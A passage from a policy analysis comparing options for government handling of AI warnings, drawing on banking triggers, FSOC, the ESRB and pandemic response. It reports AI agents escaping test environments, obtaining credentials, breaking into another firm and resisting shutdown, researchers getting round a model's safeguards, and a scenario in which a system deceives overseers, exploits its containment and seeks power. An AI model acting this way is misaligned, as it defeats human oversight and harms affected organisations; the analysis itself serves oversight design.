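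The deadlines are just as lopsided, since they cover the review of orders but not the response to a warning. A company that objects to a Homeland Security order gets an answer within five days, or can treat silence as a refusal and go to court. The Secretary of Commerce would have 14 days to answer a company's request to lift an order, and 30 days to hold a hearing and rule on a provisional order.

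The drafters had good reason to restrain officials. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reported that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. So a department with a general power can already respond quickly to an AI warning, and its response can cut off many users who have done nothing wrong. A law could protect companies from hasty orders and still require an official to respond to warnings, with reasons for acting or not acting.

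### Prompt corrective action

Congress wrote a rule of this kind for bank regulators after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Most did not, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. A law enacted in December 1991 requires regulators to take specified steps as a bank's capital falls, a system known as prompt corrective action.

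A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners after it paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance fund. Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets in several ways, and the worst result generally decides the bank's category. The table gives two of the current ratios. When regulators calculate risk-weighted assets, they count a risky loan more heavily than, for example, a government bond. They make no such adjustment for the leverage ratio.

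| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No corrective action |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits gathered through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth; approval for acquisitions and new branches |
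| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or new management; limits on executives' pay |
| Critically undercapitalised | A separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Closure or an approved alternative within 90 days |

The last row requires a regulator to put a bank into receivership or conservatorship, in which an outside official takes control, within 90 days of the bank becoming critically undercapitalised. The regulator can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why this would better protect the insurance fund. It must reconsider that choice every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The law allows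 a narrow exception for a recovering bank, which the heads of both agencies must certify as viable.

Bank regulators must act or explain in writing why they have not, and after about a year they can rarely choose not to act. They keep some discretion until then because closing a bank that could recover would also be a mistake. The law also requires an inspector general to investigate any failure that costs the insurance fund a material amount and to report on how the regulator supervised the bank. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the kill switch bill includes an equivalent review.

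### What the triggers did after 2008

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the rule's performance in June 2011. More than 300 insured banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. Regulators' use of prompt corrective action had grown tenfold since 2008, so the triggers did lead regulators to act. But every bank that underwent the process because of low capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were comparable to those at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

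That is a poor result for a rule meant to close banks while they still had capital. The GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late indicator. A bank usually makes bad loans, then loses income, and only later records losses large enough to reduce its capital. By the time its capital ratio falls below a threshold, the bank may be beyond rescue. The GAO tested other indicators, including the quality of a bank's loans and its access to cash, and found they helped predict failure.

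Regulators had often noticed trouble much earlier. They could act before any capital trigger applied, but the GAO found that they did so inconsistently. Congress had partly anticipated this in the 1991 law, which also told regulators to set standards for matters other than capital, including earnings and asset quality. Those standards could have caught problems early, but a 1994 law let regulators use flexible guidelines instead, so enforcement stayed discretionary.

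However, the comparison among failed banks probably understates the rule's benefit, because it leaves out banks that raised money to stay out of the lower categories and survived. Regulators told the GAO that the rule encouraged banks to add capital and made closures more orderly, and both claims are plausible. The GAO recommended that regulators consider adding better triggers to the existing ones.

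### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without entering a category that required corrective action. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Capital rules did not require it to count most of those losses. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were preparing to withdraw over $100 billion the next day.

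The Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of the bank and its parent company, though California also supervised the bank. So the warning signs had an owner, with staff who knew the bank and the legal power to make it change. According to the Fed's own review, published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. In 2021 supervisors had found basic weaknesses in its plans for a shortage of cash, but they continued to rate this area as satisfactory. They lowered the bank's management rating in August 2022 and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but had not issued it when the bank failed seven months later.

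The review concluded that supervisors did not fully grasp how vulnerable the bank had become and failed to make it fix known problems quickly enough. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. This suggests that getting an agency to act may be harder than choosing the right one. An AI office would face the same pressure under a president who wants the industry to move fast, and its staff would have months of uncertain test results to argue about.

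The Silicon Valley Bank case therefore strongly supports using triggers, but it also shows the risk of choosing the wrong ones. In each of the 31 findings, supervisors asked the bank to fix something, but missing a deadline did not automatically lead to a penalty or restriction. A rule that stopped the bank from growing when it missed a deadline to fix a serious problem might have worked better than the trigger based on its capital ratio, which failed.

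### The Health Department in the pandemic

Congress also chose a clear lead for health emergencies. A 2006 law put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of the federal public health and medical response and created a senior position there to lead preparations. But the law had no equivalent of the bank triggers. The department could declare an emergency when it judged there was one, and was largely free to decide what to do next.

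The arrangement was already unclear before COVID-19. In 2019 the department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic starting in China. Participants were unsure how the department would share the lead with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which normally coordinates responses to hurricanes and other disasters. The government had not resolved this when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

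Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and on 19 March FEMA took over coordination of the federal response from the Health Department. Pence had replaced the health secretary as head of the White House task force only three weeks earlier, so leadership changed twice when early decisions mattered most.

The handover to FEMA was defensible, because by mid-March the government needed to move masks and ventilators around the country and FEMA had more experience of logistics. The government's mistake was to work out the division of labour during the emergency. An AI incident could easily raise the same difficulty, because it might start as a strange test result, turn into a cyberattack and end as a criminal case. CAISI, CISA and the FBI would each have a reasonable claim to lead at some point. A statute could specify when the lead passes from one agency to another and who keeps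 responsibility for the original warning.

In January 2022 the GAO put the Health Department's leadership of public health emergencies on its high-risk list, which covers federal activities that need major reform. It said it had found persistent deficiencies for more than a decade, including unclear roles and incomplete data. The department had not carried out 72 of the 115 recommendations the GAO had made in this area since 2007. Congress created a permanent White House pandemic office at the end of 2022, but for most of the previous 15 years the department had faced few consequences for its weaknesses as lead agency.

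### An AI trigger without a capital ratio

The obvious objection to copying the banking rule is that AI has no accepted number, comparable to a bank's capital ratio, for how close a model is to doing serious harm. Every American bank calculates its capital under common accounting rules and reports it each quarter, and examiners can check the figures.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is easy to count, and the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill use it to define which models they cover. But it is a poor warning signal, because it stays the same if a finished model starts to misbehave. Test scores are better evidence of danger, but they depend on how hard the tester tries, and developers run many of the tests themselves. The tests also go out of date quickly, because models can go from failing one to scoring nearly perfectly within a year or two. A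 high score on a hacking test also doesn't show whether the developer can contain the model.

The best reply is that a trigger can be an event instead of a ratio. American nuclear plants already work this way. Operators sort abnormal events into four emergency classes, according to conditions set out in advance, and must be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. They do not need a single number for the safety of a reactor. An AI version might look like this, with deadlines that are only illustrative:

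| Event | What the developer must do | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks a limit but stays inside its test environment | Record it and fix the cause within 14 days | Inspect the records every quarter |
| An agent reaches the internet without permission, or obtains credentials it should not have | Stop the run at once and report within 24 hours | Decide within 72 hours whether the run may restart, with written reasons |
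| An agent enters another organisation's systems, or resists an attempt to stop it | Stop all similar runs, preserve the logs and warn the victim | Keep the halt in place until an outside expert confirms the repair, or tell Congress within seven days why not |

These events can be identified without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and most of them leave traces in a developer's logs. They can also come early, as the first sightings at OpenAI did, whereas the capital triggers were often reached when it was already too late to save the bank.

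Event triggers also have weaknesses. A developer that never looks at its logs will have no events to report, much as a bank that is slow to admit its losses looks healthy. A developer could also give its agents unrestricted internet access, so that using it would break no limit. The law would therefore have to set minimum limits on agents and minimum standards for monitoring, and let inspectors see the logs without notice. Some dangers, such as a model explaining to a user how to make a pathogen, would not produce such an event. For those, the agency would need a more general duty to answer serious warnings in writing.

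False alarms are probably the bigger practical problem. Companies run very large numbers of agents, and minor violations may be common. If the second row of the table applied several times a day, officials would start to approve restarts by habit. This is why the first row requires so little of the agency. Regulators could also revise the list each year as they learn which events tend to come before serious ones, which is roughly what the GAO wanted for banks.

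### The five questions applied

The FRONTIER Act has the best rule for who must receive the warning, because a developer would have three days to tell one official, the under secretary. Its confidential channel would also be open to the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face could use it. However, the under secretary would have to review only the reports from developers, so a warning from the hacked company could go unread.

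None of the proposals specifies who must decide and by when. The FRONTIER Act would be easy to fix because it already sets deadlines for almost everyone else. One sentence requiring the Secretary of Commerce to answer a referral within 72 hours, with reasons, would solve most of the problem. A similar deadline for the under secretary would cover incidents that fall short of an imminent catastrophe.

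The Commerce and Homeland Security proposals would give the agency powers as strong as most people would want in an emergency. They offer less for a small warning, when an official might only want to pause one test for a few days. The Commerce Department also promotes American technology exports, which could make it reluctant to restrict an important product. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, and Congress broke it up in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry.

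What happens when an agency fails to act depends heavily on whether the law says it "may" or "must" act. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, a court can compel an agency to take an action it has unlawfully withheld, but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that this applies only to a specific action the law requires. Since the bills say that officials "may" issue an emergency order, a court could hardly ever make them do so. A court could enforce a duty to answer within 72 hours, but someone with a right to sue would have to bring the case, and the ruling might come months too late. An automatic halt, or an inspector general's review after every serious failure, would be more dependable.

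A statute would survive a change of president, but it would not protect the agency's budget. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025 even though Congress had not repealed the laws that give it its duties. The Energy Department's programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Bank regulators are better protected because they do not depend on annual appropriations. The FDIC, for example, is funded mainly by premiums that banks pay. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Extending that fee to cover incident response would give the new office a steadier income than any of the other candidates would have.

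## An AI stability council

An agency can act only on the warnings that reach it, and several organisations may each hold part of the evidence about one dangerous AI system. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face had the records of a break-in and OpenAI had alerts about its own agents. The intruder had also compromised a customer of a third firm, Modal, according to a Reuters report cited in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A stability council would be a standing group of existing regulators that combines such evidence, names the most serious warnings and presses its members to act on them. Easterly's weekly risks council would do some of this, but without a statute. The United States and the European Union both set up statutory councils for finance after the 2008 crisis, so there are about 16 years of evidence on how they work.

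### The Geotechnology Stability Board

The fullest proposal for an AI council comes from Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), they called for an international "Geotechnology Stability Board" to respond to dangerous AI events. They also wanted a scientific panel to assess AI risks and an arrangement to limit an arms race between the United States and China.

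Bremmer and Suleyman modeled their AI board on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and supervisors to look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate a response. The AI board would pool the expertise of national regulators in the same way and try to stop a crisis from spreading. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies. Bremmer and Suleyman want it to have the "clear authority" to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone has put online, or to direct national authorities to do so.

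The Financial Stability Board has nothing close to that power, since its decisions do not legally bind its members. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about the risks of frontier AI models, especially to cybersecurity, in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors published at the end of August (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He called on authorities to support the safe release of models. The warning draws on the views of well-informed people, but no minister has to reply to it.

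Governments would therefore have to give an AI board a power they have never given its financial counterpart. The essay does not specify how the board's members would vote, how quickly they must decide or what would happen if a country refused to comply. Speed would matter a great deal for open-weight models, because removing the original file does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

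Nobody appears to have drafted a US statute that would give responsibility for AI risks across the economy to an AI counterpart of FSOC, the council of American financial regulators. The closest proposal is the AI Risk Board in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July. The heads of NIST, CISA, the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The board would also include outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The director of national intelligence would have to give the board access to relevant cyber threat information, including classified information if necessary.

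The board's membership is well suited to spotting a pattern, but its duties under the bill are to develop a process for testing which capabilities are dangerous and to write best practices for developers. The bill would also set up a channel for voluntary reports of AI incidents, defined broadly enough to include many near-misses, but the reports would go to NIST, and the board would not have to read them.

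### Plans for finance, reviews and testing

Two other bills and one industry plan sound like a stability council and would do something else.

Warner and Senator John Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 6 August to give FSOC duties on AI in the financial sector. It revives their December 2023 bill, *S. 3554* (U.S. Senate, 2023). According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, FSOC would have 180 days to report on threats such as market manipulation and autonomous agents, and the agencies on the council would be expected to carry out its recommendations under existing procedures. Regulators would also run exercises with private firms to prepare for disruptions caused by AI. FSOC would be a plausible owner of a warning that many banks' trading agents were about to sell the same asset at once, but it would have no particular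 reason to respond if an agent escaped from a laboratory and broke into a software company.

The second bill, from November, would create a cyber and AI review board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the bill followed a series of technology outages, and that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents. A review board normally works out what went wrong after an incident. The Department of Homeland Security had one for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, from 2022. In 2024, that board published a frank report blaming Microsoft for an avoidable intrusion into the email accounts of senior American officials. The department dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A board created by statute would be harder to shut down,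 and its findings could show which early signs to look for next time. However, it would normally start work only after an incident, so it could not be the owner of early-warning signals.

The industry plan comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, frontier developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous capabilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate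 a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reported that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now planning their own body. They hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI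 Safety Group Takes Shape*.

A mandatory council would own one kind of warning, a failed test, because the failure would block the model's release. If the council were voluntary, it would only receive warnings. It would also look mainly at models about to go on sale, so it could easily have missed the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want companies to guarantee testers access to internal models as well, under multi-year agreements that neither side can quietly abandon. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before 2008.

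Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received credible information from at least five sources that the Texas financier Allen Stanford might be running a fraud. Its staff dropped the matter, partly because they doubted that the certificates of deposit he was selling were securities and therefore within its jurisdiction. In 2009, the SEC charged Stanford with a fraud of about $8 billion. A body set up to test AI models on sale could make the same mistake by dropping a warning about a model that isn't on sale.

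### What FSOC can do

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is the best American example of a stability council because it covers a whole sector and was created by statute. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave it ten voting members, including the Treasury secretary as chair and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the FDIC. It has four main tools, each harder to use than the last.

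The Financial Stability Oversight Council starts by monitoring the financial system. It must meet at least once a quarter, and a research office in the Treasury can subpoena data from financial firms on its behalf. At its meeting on 25 March 2026, for example, Treasury officials presented a quarterly monitor of financial stability. They said that oil price shocks had made markets volatile but that the system remained stable (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2026).

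Every year the council reports to Congress on emerging threats. Each voting member must also sign a statement on whether the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability and, if not, what more they should do. This requirement is meant to make individuals answer for a collective judgement. But members have generally signed a common text calling for more action along the lines of the report, so the signatures do little to show who should act.

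The United States already has an act-or-explain rule for financial warnings. If the council thinks a financial activity is dangerous, it can recommend stricter rules to the agency that regulates the activity, after consulting the agency and asking for public comments. The agency must then impose those rules, or similar ones the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not.

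The council's last tool is designation. It can designate a large nonbank financial company, by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, if it decides that the company's failure or activities could threaten the whole system. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it. The company can ask for a hearing before the decision becomes final and challenge it in court afterwards. The council must review each designation every year.

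### FSOC's record

The council has designated four such companies, three of them insurers. It chose AIG and GE Capital (General Electric's lending arm) in July 2013, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018, none was still on the list.

GE Capital is the successful case. Its parent company sold most of the business, partly to escape the stricter supervision, and the council removed the designation in June 2016 because GE Capital was much smaller and no longer posed the same risk. AIG had also shrunk a great deal by the time the council released it in 2017. Prudential had changed much less, and its removal in 2018 owed more to a new administration that disliked designations.

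In March 2016 a federal judge in Washington, Rosemary Collyer, ruled that MetLife's designation was arbitrary and capricious and overturned it. The council's guidance had committed it to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the council had assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would follow. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in January 2018.

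This ruling is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy designation for AI. A council that wanted to place a frontier developer under special supervision might have to show how likely a catastrophe was, with far less data than FSOC had on insurance companies. The process was also slow. MetLife's last stage of review took about 17 months, long enough for a developer to release several generations of models. Congress could avoid some of this by naming the conditions for designation in the statute, such as a control incident outside the company's own systems. The council would then have to prove that a condition had been met rather than how likely a catastrophe was.

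FSOC came closest to using its act-or-explain power in November 2012. Money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts, had suffered a run in 2008, but in the summer of 2012 the SEC's chair failed to win majority support on the commission for reforming them. FSOC then published draft recommendations to the SEC and asked for comments. The SEC adopted its own reforms in July 2014, and FSOC never finalized its recommendations. Its pressure probably helped, since it revived a stalled reform. But investors rushed out of some of the same funds in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to rescue them again.

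The bank failures of March 2023 are stronger evidence against the council. Its December 2022 annual report described banks as resilient overall. The report noted that rising interest rates had reduced the value of banks' bonds, but its main warnings did not include the combination of bond losses and a large share of uninsured deposits that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. The council's bigger projects in those years included climate risk, digital assets and nonbank financial firms.

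Two of the council's members had the main pieces of the warning, so missing information was not the main problem. The FDIC reported publicly in February 2023 that American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their securities, and the Federal Reserve had its supervisors' findings on Silicon Valley Bank. The council still did not demand that a particular regulator act by a particular date.

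The council's work on AI also shows how much depends on its chair. FSOC highlighted the risks of AI in its 2023 annual report, according to American Banker's *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI*. Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a series of roundtables to explore what the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* calls "the highest-value AI use cases" in finance. The roundtables also cover cybersecurity and financial stability, but most of the programme is about helping firms use AI.

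Members of Congress have asked the council to do more. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2025), they urged Bessent to set up a working group on how a sudden fall in the value of AI companies would affect the financial system. The AI Bubble Transparency Act, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) described in June, would require a public report on financial firms' exposure to AI-related debt and shares. Both proposals concern the price of AI investments, not the behaviour of AI models.

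### Act or explain in Europe

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which has no power to regulate, has used act-or-explain rules much more often. It began work in 2011 under the president of the European Central Bank, and its members include the governors of the EU's national central banks.

The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations, but only a recommendation requires a reply. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and it includes a timetable. The addressee, which might be a government or a national regulator, must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. The report goes to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the EU's governments and the European Commission. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the other recipients, and Parliament can question the ESRB's chair about the case, but there are no fines.

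Housing is the best test of this system. In November 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries, including Austria, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, that rising house prices and household debt could threaten their economies in the medium term. It warned five more in 2019, including Germany. It later issued recommendations to countries whose response it judged too weak.

| Country | Warning | Recommendation | What national authorities did |
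|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 2016 | 2019 | Limited mortgages to a share of the home's value from January 2021 |
| Austria | 2016 | 2021 | Replaced voluntary guidelines with binding limits on mortgages from August 2022 |
| Netherlands | 2016 | 2019 | Kept letting buyers borrow the full value of a home, but made banks hold more capital against mortgages from 2022 |
| Germany | 2019 | 2021 | Announced higher capital requirements for banks in January 2022, but set no binding limits for borrowers |

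The "act or explain" method seems to have had some effect. Austria and Luxembourg adopted the rules that their authorities had avoided after the first warning, although growing domestic concern about house prices might have produced the same rules anyway. The Dutch case shows the method's limits. The ESRB recommended a lower cap on mortgages, but the government did not want to shut out first-time buyers, and little happened after that.

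It was also very slow. Austria's binding limits arrived almost six years after its warning, when most of the boom had happened. Prices fell in Germany, Austria and Luxembourg after interest rates rose in 2022, and their banks came through without a crisis. The new rules can have contributed only a little to that, because they did not apply to the many loans that banks had already made.

An AI agent might act too quickly for the exchange of letters that suits a housing boom. Under FSOC's 90-day limit, an agency that received a recommendation on the day of OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have had until 25 September to explain itself, more than ten weeks after the break-in began. An AI council would need a deadline of days for urgent cases. The slower European procedure might still suit some gradual problems, such as developers' habit of testing their most capable models with weak isolation.

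### A divided committee

The pandemic is a test case for how a council behaves when its members disagree. When a disease may be an international emergency, the WHO director-general convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee advises on whether to declare an emergency, but the director-general decides.

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020 and split almost evenly, and it was still divided when it met again the next day. WHO then knew of fewer than 600 confirmed cases, only ten outside China, and several members thought it was too early for a declaration. They also complained that the system was all or nothing, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, did not declare an emergency. A week later there were almost 8,000 confirmed cases, 82 of them in 18 other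 countries. When the committee met again on 30 January, nearly all its members supported a declaration, and Tedros declared an emergency that day.

The delay probably did little harm, since many governments waited more than a month after the declaration to act anyway. But it shows that experts with the same evidence can disagree because they differ on how much proof a warning needs. By the time the doubters agreed, the virus had spread to many more places. An AI council would probably split the same way over a strange test result, especially if it included members whose job was to promote the industry.

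WHO's rules do contain a solution, because the committee only advises and one person owns the decision. In July 2022 the committee on mpox, a viral disease then spreading quickly in Europe and the Americas, split nine to six against declaring an emergency. Tedros declared one anyway and gave his reasons publicly. FSOC has no equivalent, because even its chair cannot designate a company without the votes of at least six other members.

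In May 2021, after the first year of COVID-19, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response proposed a Global Health Threats Council made up mainly of heads of state and government. The council would have kept political attention on pandemics between outbreaks, monitored progress, and held countries and international bodies to account, partly by publishing reports on them. The panel reasoned that health ministers had heard the warnings but lacked the authority to get the rest of their governments to act.

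Governments never created the pandemic council. The G20 set up a joint task force of finance and health officials in October 2021, and a UN declaration on pandemics in September 2023 left the council out. Leaders had little reason to join a body whose job was to criticise them. The council would have been better at raising money for preparedness than at handling alerts, because presidents and prime ministers cannot meet every time a laboratory reports an odd result. The same is probably true of an AI council of cabinet secretaries, which would need deputies or permanent staff for daily work.

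### Shared information and shared responsibility

The argument for a council is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for finance. American banks have supervisors who see their books, whereas evidence about AI goes to agencies with different jobs. CISA hears from hacked companies, the FBI from victims of crime, and the FTC from consumers, while CAISI runs its own tests. Each might reasonably treat its own evidence as minor. A council that saw all of it could notice that AI agents from several developers had left their test environments in the same few months, and could learn more about the industry from that pattern than from any single case. It would also make it harder for one agency to suppress a warning for its own reasons.

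However, even diligent regulators on a council can each assume that another will act. In 2023 the Federal Reserve was the natural agency to deal with Silicon Valley Bank, so the other members of FSOC had no clear reason to step in when the Fed was slow to act. A council can even make things worse if its existence persuades Congress that the problem is being handled.

An AI council created today would often ask its members to do things they have no authority to do. When FSOC sends a recommendation to the SEC, the SEC can legally carry it out, but no American agency has clear authority to pause a test inside an AI laboratory. A council therefore makes more sense as an addition to a lead agency with emergency powers, such as the office in the FRONTIER Act, than as a substitute for one.

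To remedy the risk of shared responsibility, the council could assign each serious warning to one named member at the meeting where it first comes up. This is fairly simple, but neither FSOC nor the ESRB fully does it. That member would have to act or explain why not within, say, seven days, and would remain responsible for the warning until the council voted on the record to close it or reassign it. If the members could not agree on an owner, the chair would take the warning. The council would still benefit from pooling evidence, and a later investigation could identify who had decided not to act.

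### The five questions applied

The middle column of this table describes an AI council with FSOC's powers and procedures. The changes in the last column are illustrative.

| | AI council on FSOC's model | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the warning? | The council and its research office, but members need not pass on every report | Members must share any report of a control incident within 24 hours |
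| Who must decide, and by when? | The members, by vote, with no deadline; then an agency, within 90 days of a recommendation | One named member for each warning, with seven days to answer |
| What can it order? | Nothing directly, though it can place a company under supervision | At least one member with the power to halt a test |
| What follows if it does nothing? | Usually nothing, apart from criticism in Congress | Unanswered warnings go to the president and the relevant committees of Congress |
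| Would it survive a new president? | Yes as a legal body, but perhaps not as an active one | A minimum staff, paid for by a levy on developers |

Hassabis's body would do worse on most of these. It would have the best technical staff, and it could examine models before their public release. But without government oversight, it would have the usual weakness of a voluntary scheme.

Congress did not abolish FSOC after 2017, and the council did not depend on annual appropriations, because a levy on the largest banks pays for it and its research office. The first Trump administration nevertheless cut the research office's staff by roughly a third and ended the remaining designations. The council kept meeting every quarter and publishing its annual report. A council can therefore survive and perform all its routine duties without using its strongest powers, so a statute for AI would have to require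 decisions on particular warnings as well as meetings and reports.

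## A permanent AI emergency preparedness office

Even a council that meets every week needs staff to work between meetings. A permanent preparedness office would employ people full time to forecast what AI models may soon be able to do, write response plans, rehearse those plans with other agencies and alert the president's advisers to serious warnings. The United States has an office of roughly this kind for financial crises, which Congress created in 2010, and one for pandemics, which opened in 2023. Congress has not repealed the laws behind them, but the pandemic office had no staff by mid-2025, and the Treasury has since been cutting the financial office to about a third of its former size.

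### The proposal

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made ten recommendations to the federal government, one of which was an office for AI. They divided emergency handling into detection, when officials learn of a threat; escalation, when somebody recognises that it is serious and tells senior people; and response. They considered the government weak at all three.

The office would forecast AI capabilities that matter for national security and keep in regular contact with frontier developers. It would advise agencies and Congress on how to prepare, and in an emergency it would alert the president and national security advisers. It could also settle in advance which agency does what. Wasil and colleagues suggest a mixed staff of AI engineers, risk managers and defence experts, because AI engineers may know little about disaster planning.

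The office's most concrete product would be a set of response plans, each covering one kind of emergency. A plan could specify triggers (the paper also calls them "red-lines") that put it into effect. It might also include a flowchart of first steps and a list of contacts at AI companies, computing providers and security agencies. The paper cites the Transportation Department's emergency guidebook, which firefighters use in the first minutes after a chemical spill. Regular drills would test whether the plans work.

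Wasil and colleagues argue that officials can prepare for an emergency without agreeing on how likely it is, and without slowing innovation. The first claim is convincing, since governments plan for terrorist attacks without agreeing on their likelihood. Forecasts and drills don't slow innovation, but the first step in the paper's main plan is to halt a company's most valuable project.

### The loss-of-control scenario

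The paper works through three emergencies. In one, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In another, users get around a published model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. In the third and most detailed, a company loses control of an AI system it uses for AI research. The previous version of the system made the company's research two to three times as fast, and early estimates are that the new version makes it ten times as fast.

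The table follows that scenario. Wasil and colleagues leave open which agency would do some of these jobs, but the last column assigns them all to the office.

| Stage | At the company | What the office would do |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Research speeds up sharply; worried employees do not know whom in government to tell | Interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly; run a hotline with trained staff; update its forecasts |
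| Test results | The system can tell when it is under test, is close to reliably deceiving its overseers and finds flaws in the software that contains it | Compare the results with the triggers in its plan |
| Dispute | The safety team asks for a slowdown; the leadership refuses, because a less careful competitor might get ahead | Alert the president's security advisers and explain the danger |
| First 48 hours | Work continues unless the government steps in | Put the plan into effect, so that the government halts development, secures the model's weights and convenes experts |
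| Following weeks | The company waits for a decision | Give the president options |

If nobody intervenes, the system far surpasses the best human scientists within a few days to a few months. By then, earlier versions of the system have designed most of its safeguards. It eventually tries to seize power. The paper calls this exact scenario unlikely, but it matters mainly because it shows how early the government would have to act.

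The office would probably help most with escalation. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official might receive a warning and not know where to send it, or that a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Staff who had briefed the senior official months earlier could fix both problems.

The interviews would also reach people whom Easterly's weekly council might miss. At OpenAI, for example, the employees who saw the agents' message board knew more about it than the company's incident leaders did. An official who talked to engineers every month would have had a fair chance of hearing about the board.

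The triggers are harder to get right. In the scenario, the system sometimes tries to deceive people or hack its data centre but otherwise behaves like a helpful assistant. Evaluators can find no motive and could not tell if it were lying. A trigger that required proof of bad intentions would go off too late, while one that counted every odd action might go off constantly. A specific event, such as an agent accessing the internet without authorisation, would be easier to recognise.

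The 48-hour plan also needs legal authority that the office would not have. Wasil and colleagues say the government should stop the dangerous system, and acknowledge that it may need to be given the authority to do this beforehand. The FRONTIER Act's suspension order would provide that authority if the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk. Wasil and colleagues also speculate that, in the longer term, the government would nationalise the most advanced AI development and seek an agreement with China. An office of about 20 people could prepare options for such a decision, but only the president and Congress could make it.

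### What became of the recommendations

Wasil and colleagues assumed that developers would keep reporting their safety tests under President Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. They already considered the order's reporting rule too narrow, because it did not require a company to report an alarming ability it noticed outside a formal test.

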